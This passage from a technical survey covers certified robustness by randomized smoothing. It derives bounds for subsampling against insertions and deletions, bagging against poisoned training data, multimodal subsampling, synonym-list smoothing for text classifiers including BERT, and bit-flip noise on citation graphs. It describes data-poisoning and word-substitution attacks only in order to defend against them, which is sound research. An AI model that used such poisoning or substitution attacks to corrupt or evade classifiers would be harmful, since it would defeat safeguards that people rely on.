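| Attack | n′ | m | Overlap | Cost per unit | ρ(0.8) | Majority needs p above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three inserted | 103 | 100 | 1 | 0.734 | 0.587 | 0.681 |
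| Three deleted | 97 | 97 | 0.727 | 1.376 | 0.725 | 0.637 |
| Three replaced | 100 | 97 | 0.727 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.773 |

An insertion keeps all the old subsets and adds new ones. The old subsets make up 73.4% of the enlarged total, and in the worst case the base classifier assigns a different label to every subset that contains a new element. The original label's share of the vote then falls from 0.8 to 0.8 · 0.734 = 0.587.

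Deletion removes the 27.3% of subsets that contain a deleted element and creates no new ones. In the worst case, all the removed subsets voted for the label, so the opposing votes, 20% of the original total, all remain. Their share of the remaining votes grows to 0.2/0.727 = 0.275, which leaves the label with a share of 0.725.

Replacing three elements is the same as deleting three and then inserting three. The deletion lowers the vote to 0.725. The insertion brings the collection from 97 elements back to 100 and multiplies the vote by 0.727, which gives 0.527, the same value as the formula.

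The difference is largest when the vote is nearly unanimous. If every subset votes for the label, deletions can't change the prediction as long as k elements remain, because every subset of the remaining elements is also a subset of the clean collection. The guarantee is somewhat weaker when p is estimated from samples. With 1,000 unanimous samples, which give a lower limit of 0.9931 on p, the majority rule certifies 33 deletions but only 6 insertions or 6 replacements.

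Jia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also let the attacker mix the three operations. They count a replacement as one change, so the budget r limits max(n, n′) − m, and the certificate must hold for every n′ from n − r to n + r. Under the majority rule, r replacements are always the worst case. If n′ is below n, then m = n − r whatever the value of n′, and a smaller n′ only raises the cost factor. If n′ is above n, then m = n′ − r, and the bound is

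C(n′ − r, k)/C(n′, k) − (1 − p) · C(n, k)/C(n′, k).

As n′ grows, the first term rises and the subtracted term shrinks, so the bound is lowest at n′ = n. The runner-up rule has the same worst case at every budget for which r replacements can be certified. This explains why the curves for replacements alone and for mixed attacks coincide in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

A budget can also count each insertion and each deletion as one change, so that a replacement counts as two. With a budget of three, the attacker can lower the vote to 0.587 with three insertions, 0.631 with two insertions and one deletion, 0.677 with one insertion and two deletions, or 0.725 with three deletions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) similarly splits a budget for training data into cases with exactly r₊ additions and r₋ deletions,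 and proves that treating them separately gives stronger guarantees. It bounds each case with tools from differential privacy instead of counting subsets, so it can combine changes to the training data with changes to the test input.

### Bagging against poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters a model's training set. Bagging, which Leo Breiman published in 1996 as a way to improve accuracy, trains many models on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. For the certificate, the training set is the input, and the base classifier is the whole procedure of training a model on k examples and using it to label one fixed test example. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, including a random one.

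Bagging draws with replacement, so the same example can appear twice in a sample. There are n^k equally likely ordered samples of the clean set, and powers take the place of the binomial coefficients:

overlap = (m/n)^k, and ρ(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + (m/n)^k) · (n/n′)^k).

For n = 100, k = 10 and p = 0.8, the bounds are 0.595 for three insertions, 0.729 for three deletions and 0.537 for three replacements. They are slightly higher than before because drawing the same element more than once leaves fewer distinct elements in a sample.

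With powers, one can solve the runner-up condition for r directly. Writing g for the lead p − p₂, the label is certified when

- r < n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/k)) for replacements,
- r < n · (1 − (1 − g)^(1/k)) for deletions,
- r < n · ((1 + g)^(1/k) − 1) for insertions.

A lead of 0.8 with n = 60,000 and k = 100 therefore certifies 305 replacements, 353 insertions or 957 deletions.

In 2020, Jia and colleagues tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on 100 images each. The vote was correct and certified for 91.1% of the 10,000 test digits when an attacker could change any 100 training images. The overlap at that budget is 0.846, so the correct class led by at least 0.307 in the vote on each of these digits. Training also took little computation, since the 1,000 samples together contain fewer than twice as many images as the full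 training set.

The procedure used the same 1,000 networks for all test digits and divided the permitted error probability among the digits, so all the certified radii are correct at once with 99.9% confidence. This division reduces the lower limit on p to 0.982 even for a unanimous vote, which caps the radius at 393 images for k = 100.

On the smaller task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, bagging with k = 50 certified 96.95% of test images against 50 poisoned examples, while earlier certificates gave 0%. One of those earlier methods flips pixel values and labels at random and certifies a number of changed values. The comparison converts that number to whole images by dividing it by 785, the number of values in one labelled image, so a method designed for small changes to many examples was bound to do badly. On CIFAR-10, training the networks on features from a model pretrained on ImageNet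 raised the certified accuracy considerably, but the certificates then hold only if nobody has poisoned the pretrained model.

A defender may receive the training set only after the attacker has altered it, and must then measure p on the poisoned set. The certificate can still prove that training on the clean set would have given the same label. The deletion bound now applies to insertions, because removing the inserted examples restores the clean set. Suppose a set of 100 examples includes three inserted ones, and a label gets 80% of the vote with k = 10 and no repeated draws. The 97 clean examples would have given that label at least 72.5% of the vote.

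Certifying each test example separately allows a different worst-case training set for each one, but an actual attacker has to choose a single training set for all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore solves an integer program to compute the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned set can change. The paper also replaces the random draws with a hash function to control how many samples can contain any one poisoned example.

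### Point clouds

Liu and colleagues draw without replacement, so the binomial formulas apply unchanged. In 2021 they tested the formulas on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, each given as 2,048 points. Their base classifier, PointNet, labelled 10,000 random subsets of each object, each containing k = 16 points. They also trained PointNet on such small subsets, which substantially improved the certified accuracy.

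The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 30 modified points on 69.7% of the test objects. The overlap is 0.789, so these objects had a lead above 0.42. An actual attack of the same size reduced the accuracy of an unprotected PointNet to 0%.

Gaussian noise also certified 0% at this budget. An attacker can move a point by up to 3.46 within the space that contains the objects, so certifying even one modified point requires a Gaussian radius of 3.46. With the noise level used, σ = 0.5, p would have to be within about 2·10⁻¹² of 1.

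For deletions, the certified accuracy was 73.4% with 50 points removed, 64.3% with 100 and 53.5% with 150. With k = 16, at most 86 replaced points can be certified, whatever the vote, because the overlap is below one half beyond that. The deletion bound has no such limit. With 150 points deleted, the overlap is only 0.295, but a lead above 0.705 is enough to certify the prediction. A defence without a proof, which discards outlying points before classifying, had accuracies of 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% under one deletion attack. These figures are only upper limits on its robustness.

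### Several kinds of input at once

A model may take a video's images and its sound together, and an attacker may alter both. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, draw kᵢ elements from each modality i independently. The number of possible outcomes is then the product of the numbers for the separate modalities, and an outcome is shared only if the subset from every modality is shared. With products running over all modalities,

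overlap = ∏ C(mᵢ, kᵢ)/C(nᵢ, kᵢ), and the cost per unit is ∏ C(nᵢ, kᵢ)/C(nᵢ′, kᵢ).

The three regions and the form of the bound stay the same. Each modality has its own budget rᵢ, and the attacker may use all the budgets at once.

In their first experiment, the classifier had to recognise one of seven emotions in short videos of actors. Each video has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, of which the defender keeps 5 and 1,000. If the attacker modifies eight frames of each kind, the overlap is 0.675 · 0.904 = 0.610, and the runner-up rule requires a lead of 0.78. Wang and colleagues certified more than 40% of the test videos at this budget. For comparison, they pooled all frames into one list, kept 3,000 at random and applied the certificate of Levine and Feizi, which certified none.

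The zero is weak evidence against pooling, however, because no base classifier could have passed. The pooled overlap is 0.540, so the required lead is 0.919. Both methods estimated p from only 100 copies, and at the chosen confidence even a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of 0.915. With 1,000 copies the lead could have reached 0.98, and pooling might have certified some videos.

The same limit affects the comparison of attack types. Certified accuracy was zero with ten frames modified, more than 40% with ten added and more than 60% with ten deleted. The required leads are 0.93, 0.78 and 0.46, respectively, and 100 copies were again too few to establish the first.

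Pooling has two disadvantages. It keeps about the same fraction of every modality, and the number of image frames it keeps varies, so about one copy in twelve has at most one. Separate draws let the defender choose each kᵢ according to the threat. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, a classifier labels each pixel of a street scene as road or not, using a colour image and a depth image with n = 465,750 pixels each. For two modalities of equal size, the overlap under modification is close to exp(−(k₁r₁ + k₂r₂)/n), so only the sum k₁ + k₂ matters if the attacker can change equally many pixels in both images. As expected, they found similar results for splits of 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1 with that sum fixed at 10,000. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, keeping fewer depth pixels worked better.

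The bounds for added and deleted elements hold only if the base classifier's input doesn't reveal the elements' original positions. Inserting a frame at the start of a recording shifts all later frames, whereas modifying a pixel leaves the others in place. If the defender blanks the unsampled frames in place, the input reveals this shift, and the bound for additions no longer applies.

Random subsets also fail when the label depends on a few elements of both modalities together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMCert-style subsampling certified none of the memes that are harmful only as a combination of image and text, whatever fraction of the elements it kept.

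## Replacing each word from its own list of alternatives

Masking and subsampling hide most of an input from the base classifier. A defender worried mainly about synonym attacks can instead replace words with similar ones, so that every altered copy still has a readable word at each position. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) derived a certificate for this kind of smoothing in *SAFER*. The bound has the same form as for masking, p − Δ, but Δ now depends on which words the text contains.

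### The attacker's set and the smoothing list

Each word x has two associated sets of words. The first is its synonym set S(x), from which the attacker may choose a substitute. Ye and colleagues put two words in each other's synonym sets if their GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GloVe often gives antonyms similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, so Ye and colleagues first adjusted the vectors to push antonyms apart.

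The second set is the smoothing list L(x), from which the defender draws. To produce an altered copy, the defender independently replaces the word at each of the n positions with one drawn uniformly from that word's list. The list includes the original word, but if it has 100 entries, the word has only a 1 in 100 chance of staying the same.

The certificate covers only substitutions that the synonym sets allow, so it does not cover changing "moving" to "boring" or misspelling a word. But it can cover an attacker who changes every word of a text, which masking cannot do because every masked copy that keeps a word would then contain a changed one.

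### From one position to a whole sentence

Suppose that the attacker may replace "slow" with "sluggish" or "unhurried", and that all three words have smoothing lists of 20 words. The list for "slow" shares 16 words with the list for "sluggish" and 18 with the list for "unhurried". For one position, the overlap is the share of the clean word's list that also lies in the substitute's list,

|L(x) ∩ L(x′)| / |L(x)|,

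which is 0.8 for "sluggish" and 0.9 for "unhurried". The worst overlap at this position is the smaller of the two, 0.8.

The draws at different positions are independent, and both inputs can produce a copy only if the word drawn at every changed position lies in both lists. The overlap of the whole sentence is therefore the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. No factor exceeds 1, so the attacker gets the smallest product by choosing the r positions with the smallest worst overlaps. Writing o₁ ≤ o₂ ≤ … ≤ oₙ for the sorted worst overlaps,

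Δ = 1 − o₁·o₂·…·oᵣ.

If a word and its substitute have lists of equal size, every shared copy is equally likely under both inputs and has a likelihood ratio of 1. The three regions are then the same as under masking, and so are the bound ρ(p) = max(0, p − Δ) and the runner-up condition p − p₂ > 2Δ. Ye and colleagues also construct a base classifier that attains the bound. (Their printed proof has an intersection sign in one place where it needs a union, but the theorem is correct.)

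Suppose that in the review "a slow but moving film", the words "slow", "moving" and "film" have worst overlaps of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, while "a" and "but" have no synonyms. With r = 2, the attacker changes "slow" and "moving". The overlap is 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72, so the label can lose at most 0.28 of the vote, and the majority rule requires p above 0.78. Changing "film" as well lowers the overlap to 0.684. No other word can change, so any p above 0.816 certifies the review for every r.

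With word lists, a different five-word review would have different numbers, and two texts of equal length and equal p can have different certified radii. Under masking with two words kept, the overlap for two changes is 0.3 for every five-word text, because it depends only on n, k and r. With word lists, a text whose decisive words have closely matching lists is easy to certify, but a single word with a badly matching substitute weakens the certificate for every budget.

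### Lists of unequal size

The equal-size assumption matters a lot. Suppose that the clean word's list has 10 words, the substitute's list has 20, and they share 8. The smoothing draws each shared word with probability 1/10 before the attack and 1/20 after it, a likelihood ratio of 2, so the total probability of the shared words falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The label can therefore lose more than 0.2 of the vote, which would be the limit for an overlap of 0.8 if the lists were the same size.

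The greedy rule first takes the two unshared words, which add 0.2 to the clean probability at no cost. It takes the rest of p from the shared words, at half a unit of attacked probability per unit of clean probability. For p of at least 0.2, the bound is

ρ(p) = (p − 0.2)/2.

At p = 0.95, this gives 0.375. Subtracting 0.2 would instead give 0.75 and certify a label that can lose its majority. Even a unanimous vote guarantees only 0.4, because the substitute's list adds 12 new words that the base classifier may label differently.

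Subtraction still works if the defender subtracts the total variation distance between the two distributions. Here that distance is 0.6, which gives a valid but slightly weaker bound of 0.35.

If the substitute has the shorter list, subtraction instead gives a bound that is lower than necessary. With 20 words on the clean list, 10 on the substitute's and 8 shared, the overlap is 0.4 and each shared word becomes twice as likely after the attack. The bound is then 2·(p − 0.6), which is 0.7 at p = 0.95, while subtraction gives 0.35.

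For several changed positions, let aⱼ be the size of the clean word's list at position j, bⱼ the size of the substitute's list and sⱼ the number of words they share. With products over the changed positions,

ρ(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + ∏ sⱼ/aⱼ) · ∏ aⱼ/bⱼ).

This is the same calculation as for a collection that changes size. Ye and colleagues prove an equivalent identity in their appendix before they assume equal sizes. They need the assumption for the next step, which identifies the worst attack.

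With unequal lists, the substitute with the smallest overlap is not always the most harmful. In the first example, suppose the attacker could also choose a substitute with a list of 10 words, 7 of them shared. Its overlap is lower, 0.7 instead of 0.8, but the bound at p = 0.95 is higher, 0.65 instead of 0.375. The defender must therefore consider both the overlap and the list sizes when searching for the worst attack. A safe shortcut is to combine the smallest possible product of overlaps with the smallest possible product of the factors aⱼ/bⱼ, even if no single attack achieves both. The bound rises with each product, so the result may be lower than the bound for the worst attack but never higher.

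### How SAFER keeps the lists equal

The synonym sets would make poor smoothing lists because their sizes vary. "Slow" may have five synonyms, one of which has thirty. Ye and colleagues instead group words that are linked by chains of synonyms. If x is a synonym of y and y of z, all three belong to the same group, even if x and z are not synonyms. If a group has at most K words, every word in it has the whole group as its smoothing list. If the group is larger, each word's list consists of the K members most similar to it.

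A word and its synonym always belong to the same group, so their lists of alternatives either both have K words or are both the whole group. The two lists are therefore the same size, and the simple bound p − Δ applies.

It also means that only words in groups of more than K words contribute to Δ. All members of a smaller group have the same list, as do those of a group of exactly K, so exchanging one for another leaves the distribution of altered copies unchanged and the overlap is 1. This matters for long texts because the overlaps are multiplied. If every word had a worst overlap of 0.99, the product would fall below one half at 69 words, and no majority certificate could cover an attack on the whole text.

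However, a chain of synonyms can end at a word whose meaning is far from that of the first, so the lists can contain words that fit the sentence badly. The choice of K balances the two effects. The table shows results for a convolutional network on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which the prediction is correct and certified against an attacker who may change every word.

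| List size K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

Up to K = 100, longer lists improve the certificate and hardly affect accuracy. Beyond that, the classifier's additional mistakes on the altered texts outweigh the benefit of better overlaps. At K = 1,000, nearly every correct prediction is certified, but a third of the predictions are wrong.

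### Certified results in 2020

Ye and colleagues used K = 100 in their main experiments and let the attacker change all words at once (r = n). They trained the base classifiers on randomly altered texts and drew 5,000 copies of each test text, allowing a 1% chance of a false certificate per text. With two labels, their error margin adds 0.046 to the required lead over the runner-up, so even a unanimous vote gives a certificate only if the overlap of the whole text is above 0.523.

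The comparison methods, published in 2019 by Robin Jia and colleagues and by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, compute the range of values that each layer of a network can take when the attacker varies the words. With the same type of convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia's method and 78.74% for Huang's. On Amazon product reviews with five labels, SAFER certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% and 12.36%, respectively.

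The IMDB lead of 1.42 percentage points is weak evidence because it amounts to only about 18 of the 1,250 randomly chosen test reviews. The Amazon lead of almost 11 points, on 6,500 reviews, is much too large to be due to sampling chance.

SAFER's larger advantage was that it needs only the model's outputs. The layer-by-layer methods require models that represent whole words as vectors, so they could not be used on models that take characters or pieces of words as input. SAFER certified 82.03% of the reviews with a character-level network and 87.35% with BERT, a pretrained language model. Without smoothing, BERT's accuracy was 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under one synonym attack.

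Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, reran SAFER and measured 230 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. Their method uses uniform draws and a weighted average to simulate the exponential mechanism, a sampling rule from differential privacy. They attribute SAFER's slowness to computing the intersections of the lists. But a word's worst overlap does not depend on the rest of the sentence, so a defender can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and look it up, though each text still needs 5,000 model runs.

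### Later uses of the derivation

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the bound to search engines, where an attacker swaps synonyms in a document to move it up the results. The smoothed ranker averages a relevance score between 0 and 1 over randomly altered copies of the document. The greedy argument allows such scores because h(z) may take any value in that range. A list of top results is certified if synonym swaps cannot raise any lower-ranked document's average score to that of the last document in the list.

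They restate the equal-size assumption but build the lists differently. Each word's list contains up to a fixed number J of nearest neighbours, taken from that word's own synonym set rather than from a group linked by chains. If a word has 5 synonyms and one of those has 30, their lists differ in size whenever J is large enough. The construction therefore doesn't guarantee equal sizes, and the simple bound can fail. With the lists of 10 and 20 words above, one substitution could raise a document's average score from 0.05 to 0.625, while the simple bound would put the limit at 0.25. The certificate could be repaired by using SAFER's groups, or by combining the formula for unequal lists with a search for the worst attack.

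Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Text-CRS* that drawing synonyms uniformly ignores how much closer some are to the original word than others, and that this leads to relatively low certified accuracy. They instead add noise to the word vectors, using a distribution that makes close synonyms more likely. The certificate is then a limit on the distance between word vectors, and it can no longer be derived just by counting shared words.

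*CluCERT* certifies its synonym replacements with the masking formula, although the replacements depend on the words they hide. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the clean copy may contain "considerate" and the attacked copy "courteous". The proof assumes that the replacements are fixed once the kept positions are chosen. Under that assumption, the two inputs share no copies, and their overlap is zero, unless both words have the same replacement.

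A second step weakens the certificate further. *CluCERT* multiplies Δ by about p, assuming that the base classifier's vote is independent of whether a copy shows a changed word. With p = 0.6, p₂ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.15, this lowers the required lead from 0.30 to 0.18, so the actual lead of 0.20 is large enough to certify. But if the base classifier switches from the top label to its rival on all the affected copies, the top label gets 0.45 of the vote and the rival gets 0.55. *CluCERT*'s reported average radii, such as 3.51 words on a collection of news articles, are therefore unproven.

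## Flipping bits at random

Some inputs consist only of zeros and ones, such as the pixels of a black-and-white scan, a list of which words occur in a document, or a table of which members of a network are linked. Each position has V = 2 possible symbols, so noise can only replace a bit with its opposite. To smooth such an input, a defender can flip each bit independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.2, for example, each bit keeps its value with probability α = 0.8.

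A flipped bit looks the same as an original one, so the base classifier cannot identify the changed positions, whereas it can identify masked ones. But flipping can turn any input into any noisy copy, so a vote known with certainty to be unanimous would certify robustness for any budget, which is not true of masking.

### Agreeing positions cancel

Suppose the clean and attacked inputs differ in r of their n bits. Because the bits flip independently, P(z) is a product of n factors, one per position. Each factor is 0.8 where the copy z agrees with the clean input and 0.2 where it does not. Q(z) is the corresponding product for the attacked input. Where the two inputs agree, their factors are equal and cancel in P(z)/Q(z).

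At each of the r changed positions, the copy agrees with exactly one of the two inputs. If it shows the clean bit, the position contributes 0.8/0.2 = 4 to the ratio, and if it shows the attacker's bit, 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. For a copy that shows the attacker's bit at j of the changed positions, the ratio is therefore

P(z)/Q(z) = 4^(r − j) · (1/4)^j = 4^(r − 2j).

Only j matters, and it runs from 0 to r, so there are r + 1 regions. The unchanged positions may take any values, and the probabilities of all those values add up to 1. What remains is a binomial distribution over the changed positions:

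- clean probability of region j: C(r, j) · 0.2^j · 0.8^(r − j),
- attacked probability of region j: C(r, j) · 0.8^j · 0.2^(r − j).

The threshold does not depend on the length n, so it is the same for an input of ten bits and one of ten million. Lee and colleagues grouped copies by their distances from both inputs, counted over all n positions, which gives up to (n + 1)² groups. For a 784-pixel image, their computation takes less than a second per budget. But the table of links in a network of 2,810 members has 7.9 million entries, which would allow about 62 trillion groups. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, reduced the number of groups to r + 1 by counting distances over only the changed positions.

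For r = 2 the regions are as follows.

| Attacker's bits shown, j | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

The greedy rule takes the first two regions, which together have clean probability 0.96 and attacked probability 0.36. Reaching one half requires another 0.14 of attacked probability, which corresponds to 0.14/16 = 0.00875 of clean probability in the last region. The majority rule therefore certifies two changed bits if p exceeds 0.96 + 0.00875 = 0.96875.

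Subtracting the total variation distance, as under masking, would certify nothing here. For a single changed bit that distance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 of the vote even at p = 1. The greedy rule does better because it accounts for how much of the clean vote is lost when noisy copies get other labels. For the attacked vote to fall to one half, the base classifier must give other labels to copies with a total attacked probability of 0.5. The clean vote falls least if these copies all have the attacker's value for the changed bit, since such copies are a quarter as likely under the clean input. Their clean probability is then 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the attacked vote stays above one half whenever p exceeds 0.875.

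### Thresholds and sample sizes

The same calculation gives a threshold for every budget. The last column of the table lists how many sampled copies must all receive the label for the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p to exceed the threshold.

| Changed bits r | p must exceed | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.96875 | 218 |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 881 |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 950 |
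| 5 | 0.9970 | 2,290 |
| 6 | 0.9990 | 6,953 |

If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the limit on p is 0.9931, which certifies at most four changed bits. If one copy gets a different label, the limit falls to about 0.9908 and the radius falls to two. Lowering the confidence level to 95% raises the limit for 1,000 matching labels to 0.99701, just enough to certify five changed bits.

The thresholds for three and four bits almost coincide because the regions are coarse. At r = 3, the copies that show at most two of the attacker's bits have attacked probability 0.488, so the rule needs only a few of the copies that show all three to reach one half. The threshold is therefore close to 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. At r = 4, the bound reaches one half well inside the region with three of the attacker's bits, so the fourth changed bit raises the threshold very little.

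### Why sparse data need two flip rates

In many binary datasets, nearly all the bits are zeros. Bojchevski and colleagues run most of their experiments on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 research papers whose 7,981 citation links fill about 0.1% of the table of possible links. The classifier, a graph neural network, assigns each paper to a subject by combining the words of its abstract with those of linked papers' abstracts.

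At a flip rate of 1%, the noise removes about 80 of the real links and adds about 39,500 false ones (half of 0.01 · 2,810² ≈ 79,000, which counts each undirected link twice). A paper gains about 28 false neighbours, compared with about six real ones. Even this rate certifies almost nothing, since a certificate against one changed link would require p above 0.995. A higher rate would lower that threshold but add so many false links that the real ones would be impossible to pick out.

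Bojchevski and colleagues therefore flip ones to zeros with probability f₋ and zeros to ones with a different probability, f₊. On sparse data, a defender can make f₋ large and keep f₊ small. The average abstract in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 vocabulary words. If both probabilities are 0.1, a noisy copy keeps 46 of those words on average and gains 283 false words. With f₋ = 0.6 and f₊ = 0.01, it keeps only 20 but gains only 28, so real words make up a much larger share of the base classifier's input.

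### Regions for unequal rates

The attacker now has two budgets, r₊ for bits added (zeros turned into ones) and r₋ for bits deleted. The unchanged positions cancel as before. Each changed position contributes one of two factors to the likelihood ratio:

| Attacker's change | Copy shows the clean bit | Copy shows the attacker's bit |
|---|---|---|
| Added a one | (1 − f₊)/f₋ | f₊/(1 − f₋) |
| Deleted a one | (1 − f₋)/f₊ | f₋/(1 − f₊) |

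In both rows, going from the clean bit to the attacker's bit multiplies the ratio by the same number,

t = f₊·f₋ / ((1 − f₊)·(1 − f₋)).

It therefore makes no difference to the ratio which of the changed positions show the attacker's bit, only how many do. With j again counting them, the ratio is

[f₊/(1 − f₋)]^(j − r₋) · [f₋/(1 − f₊)]^(j − r₊),

and there are r₊ + r₋ + 1 regions.

If f₊ + f₋ is below 1, then t is below 1 and the ratio falls as j increases, so the greedy rule can visit the regions in the order j = 0, 1, 2, … and stop when it reaches p, without sorting them or computing the rest. If the rates sum to more than 1, the ratio rises with j and the rule starts from the largest j. If they sum to exactly 1, a one and a zero are equally likely to appear as a one in the copy, so the copy contains no information about the input and the ratio is 1 everywhere.

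The clean probability of a region is the probability of exactly j flips among r₊ positions that flip at rate f₊ and r₋ positions that flip at rate f₋. This is a Poisson–binomial distribution, which counts successes in independent trials whose probabilities may differ. It reduces to the binomial when the rates are equal. One can compute it by combining two binomial distributions, and dividing by the ratio gives the attacked probability. For one addition and one deletion, with f₊ = 0.01 and f₋ = 0.6, the regions are:

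| Attacker's bits shown, j | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 · 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.6 · 0.01 = 0.006 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.01 · 0.4 + 0.99 · 0.6 = 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 · 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.4 · 0.99 = 0.396 | 1/66 |

The bound reaches one half after all of the first region and 0.494 of the second, at p = 0.890.

To certify budgets r₊ and r₋, the defender only has to consider attacks that use both in full. The worst-case classifier for a smaller attack depends only on the positions that attack changes. Changing other positions as well does not affect this classifier's vote, so the larger attack can do at least as much damage. To cover r changes of any kind, the defender checks every way of splitting r into additions and deletions.

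Deletions are much easier to certify than additions at these rates, as the majority thresholds show.

| Changed bits | Both rates 0.1 | Deletions, f₊ = 0.01 and f₋ = 0.6 | Additions, same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9444 | 0.6970 | 0.8250 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | 0.8163 | 0.9859 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.8887 | 0.9896 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9325 | 0.9995 |

The noise deletes most ones anyway, so an attacker who deletes a one produces noisy copies that were already common for the clean input. An added one is easier for a worst-case base classifier to detect, because it survives the noise with probability 0.4, whereas the clean input would show a one in that position with probability only 0.01.

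### When one rate is zero

If f₊ = 0, the noise only deletes. A copy can then come from both inputs only if it shows a zero at every changed position. The clean input has r₋ ones to lose there and the attacked input has r₊, so the shared copies have clean probability f₋^r₋ and attacked probability f₋^r₊. All other copies come from only one of the inputs. The r₊ + r₋ + 1 regions reduce to three, and

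ρ(p) = max(0, p − 1 + f₋^r₋) · f₋^(r₊ − r₋).

This bound has the same form as the one for random subsets of a collection that changes size, because deleting ones at random amounts to keeping a random subset of them. If the attacker adds as many ones as it deletes, the bound is the same as the one for independent masking with β = f₋.

For additions alone, the bound is p·f₋^r₊, which is at most f₋^r₊. With f₋ = 0.8, even a unanimous vote (p = 1) certifies at most three additions, because 0.8⁴ is below one half. For deletions alone, the bound is 1 − (1 − p)/f₋^r₋, which can certify any number of deletions if p is close enough to 1. With f₋ = 0.8 and p = 0.99, it certifies 17. If instead f₋ = 0 and the noise only adds ones, the two budgets swap roles.

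Certifying only deletions is still useful because, as with poisoned training sets, the certificate also covers links that an attacker added before the defender received the network. Bojchevski and colleagues consider this the relevant case in many applications, because adding false links is easier than removing real ones.

### Radii on the citation network

In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues compared the schemes on Cora-ML for an attacker who changes the word lists. They used a graph convolutional network for every scheme, with a million noisy copies. The table gives the largest certified radius averaged over the papers.

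| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Masking, one fifth of the entries kept | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| f₊ = 0.01, f₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| f₊ = 0.01, f₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| f₊ = 0, f₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The equal rate of 0.1 was the highest that kept accuracy on clean data reasonable, and the number of entries kept in the masking baseline was the lowest that did so. Lowering f₊ from 0.01 to 0 raised the average for deletions from 12.65 to 18.66 and reduced the average for additions from 4.94 to 2.14, as expected from the limit of three.

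The figure of 9.99 is for attackers who only delete, and 3.38 is for attackers who only add. The equal-rate figure of 2.03 covers any mixture of the two. Against a mixture, the unequal rates can certify no more changes than they do for additions alone, so the figure to compare with 2.03 is at most 3.38. The gain is real but much smaller than fivefold. A defender who has reason to expect deletions gets the full benefit.

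The classifiers lost little accuracy to the noise in these experiments. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points across the settings compared for word changes, and was even higher with moderate noise than for the unsmoothed network. Bojchevski and colleagues compare this to dropout, a common training method that switches off random parts of a network.

Links were harder to certify than words, and added links were the hardest. In an experiment that protected links and words together, the noise deleted links with probability 0.4 and added them with probability 0.00002, creating about 79 false links in the whole network. At these rates, the majority rule certifies a prediction against one deleted link if p exceeds 0.80, but against one added link only if p exceeds 0.99998. Raising the deletion probability f₋ above one half would lower the threshold for added links to a practical level,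 but accuracy falls faster when the noise removes links than when it removes words. The data also make certification harder, because the predicted label of a paper with six neighbours can change after an attacker links it to a few papers on another subject.

Links and words can have separate rates because the two kinds of noise are independent. A region is then a pair of counts, one for changed links and one for changed words, and its probabilities and ratio are products of the separate values. With r changes to the links and r′ to the words, there are (r + 1)(r′ + 1) regions, which the greedy rule does have to sort. Each additional group of positions with its own rates multiplies the number of regions again. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which adjusts the noise to different parts of the input, does not use this exact bound because the time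 needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of distinct rates. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses only two rates and separate budgets for additions and deletions.

Sparse data is the main reason to use unequal rates, but they also helped on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. Lowering f₊ from 0.2 to 0.1 while keeping f₋ at 0.2 increased the number of images certified against deletions and left the number certified against additions about the same. The thresholds became stricter, rising from 0.875 to 0.889 for one deletion and to 0.9375 for one addition. The gain must therefore have come from the base classifier, which labelled the cleaner copies more reliably.

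### The same model under a Gaussian bound

A defender could also treat the bits as real numbers, add Gaussian noise and use the certificate of Cohen and colleagues. Flipping r bits moves the input by a Euclidean distance of √r, so the certificate covers r flips if its radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), is larger than √r.

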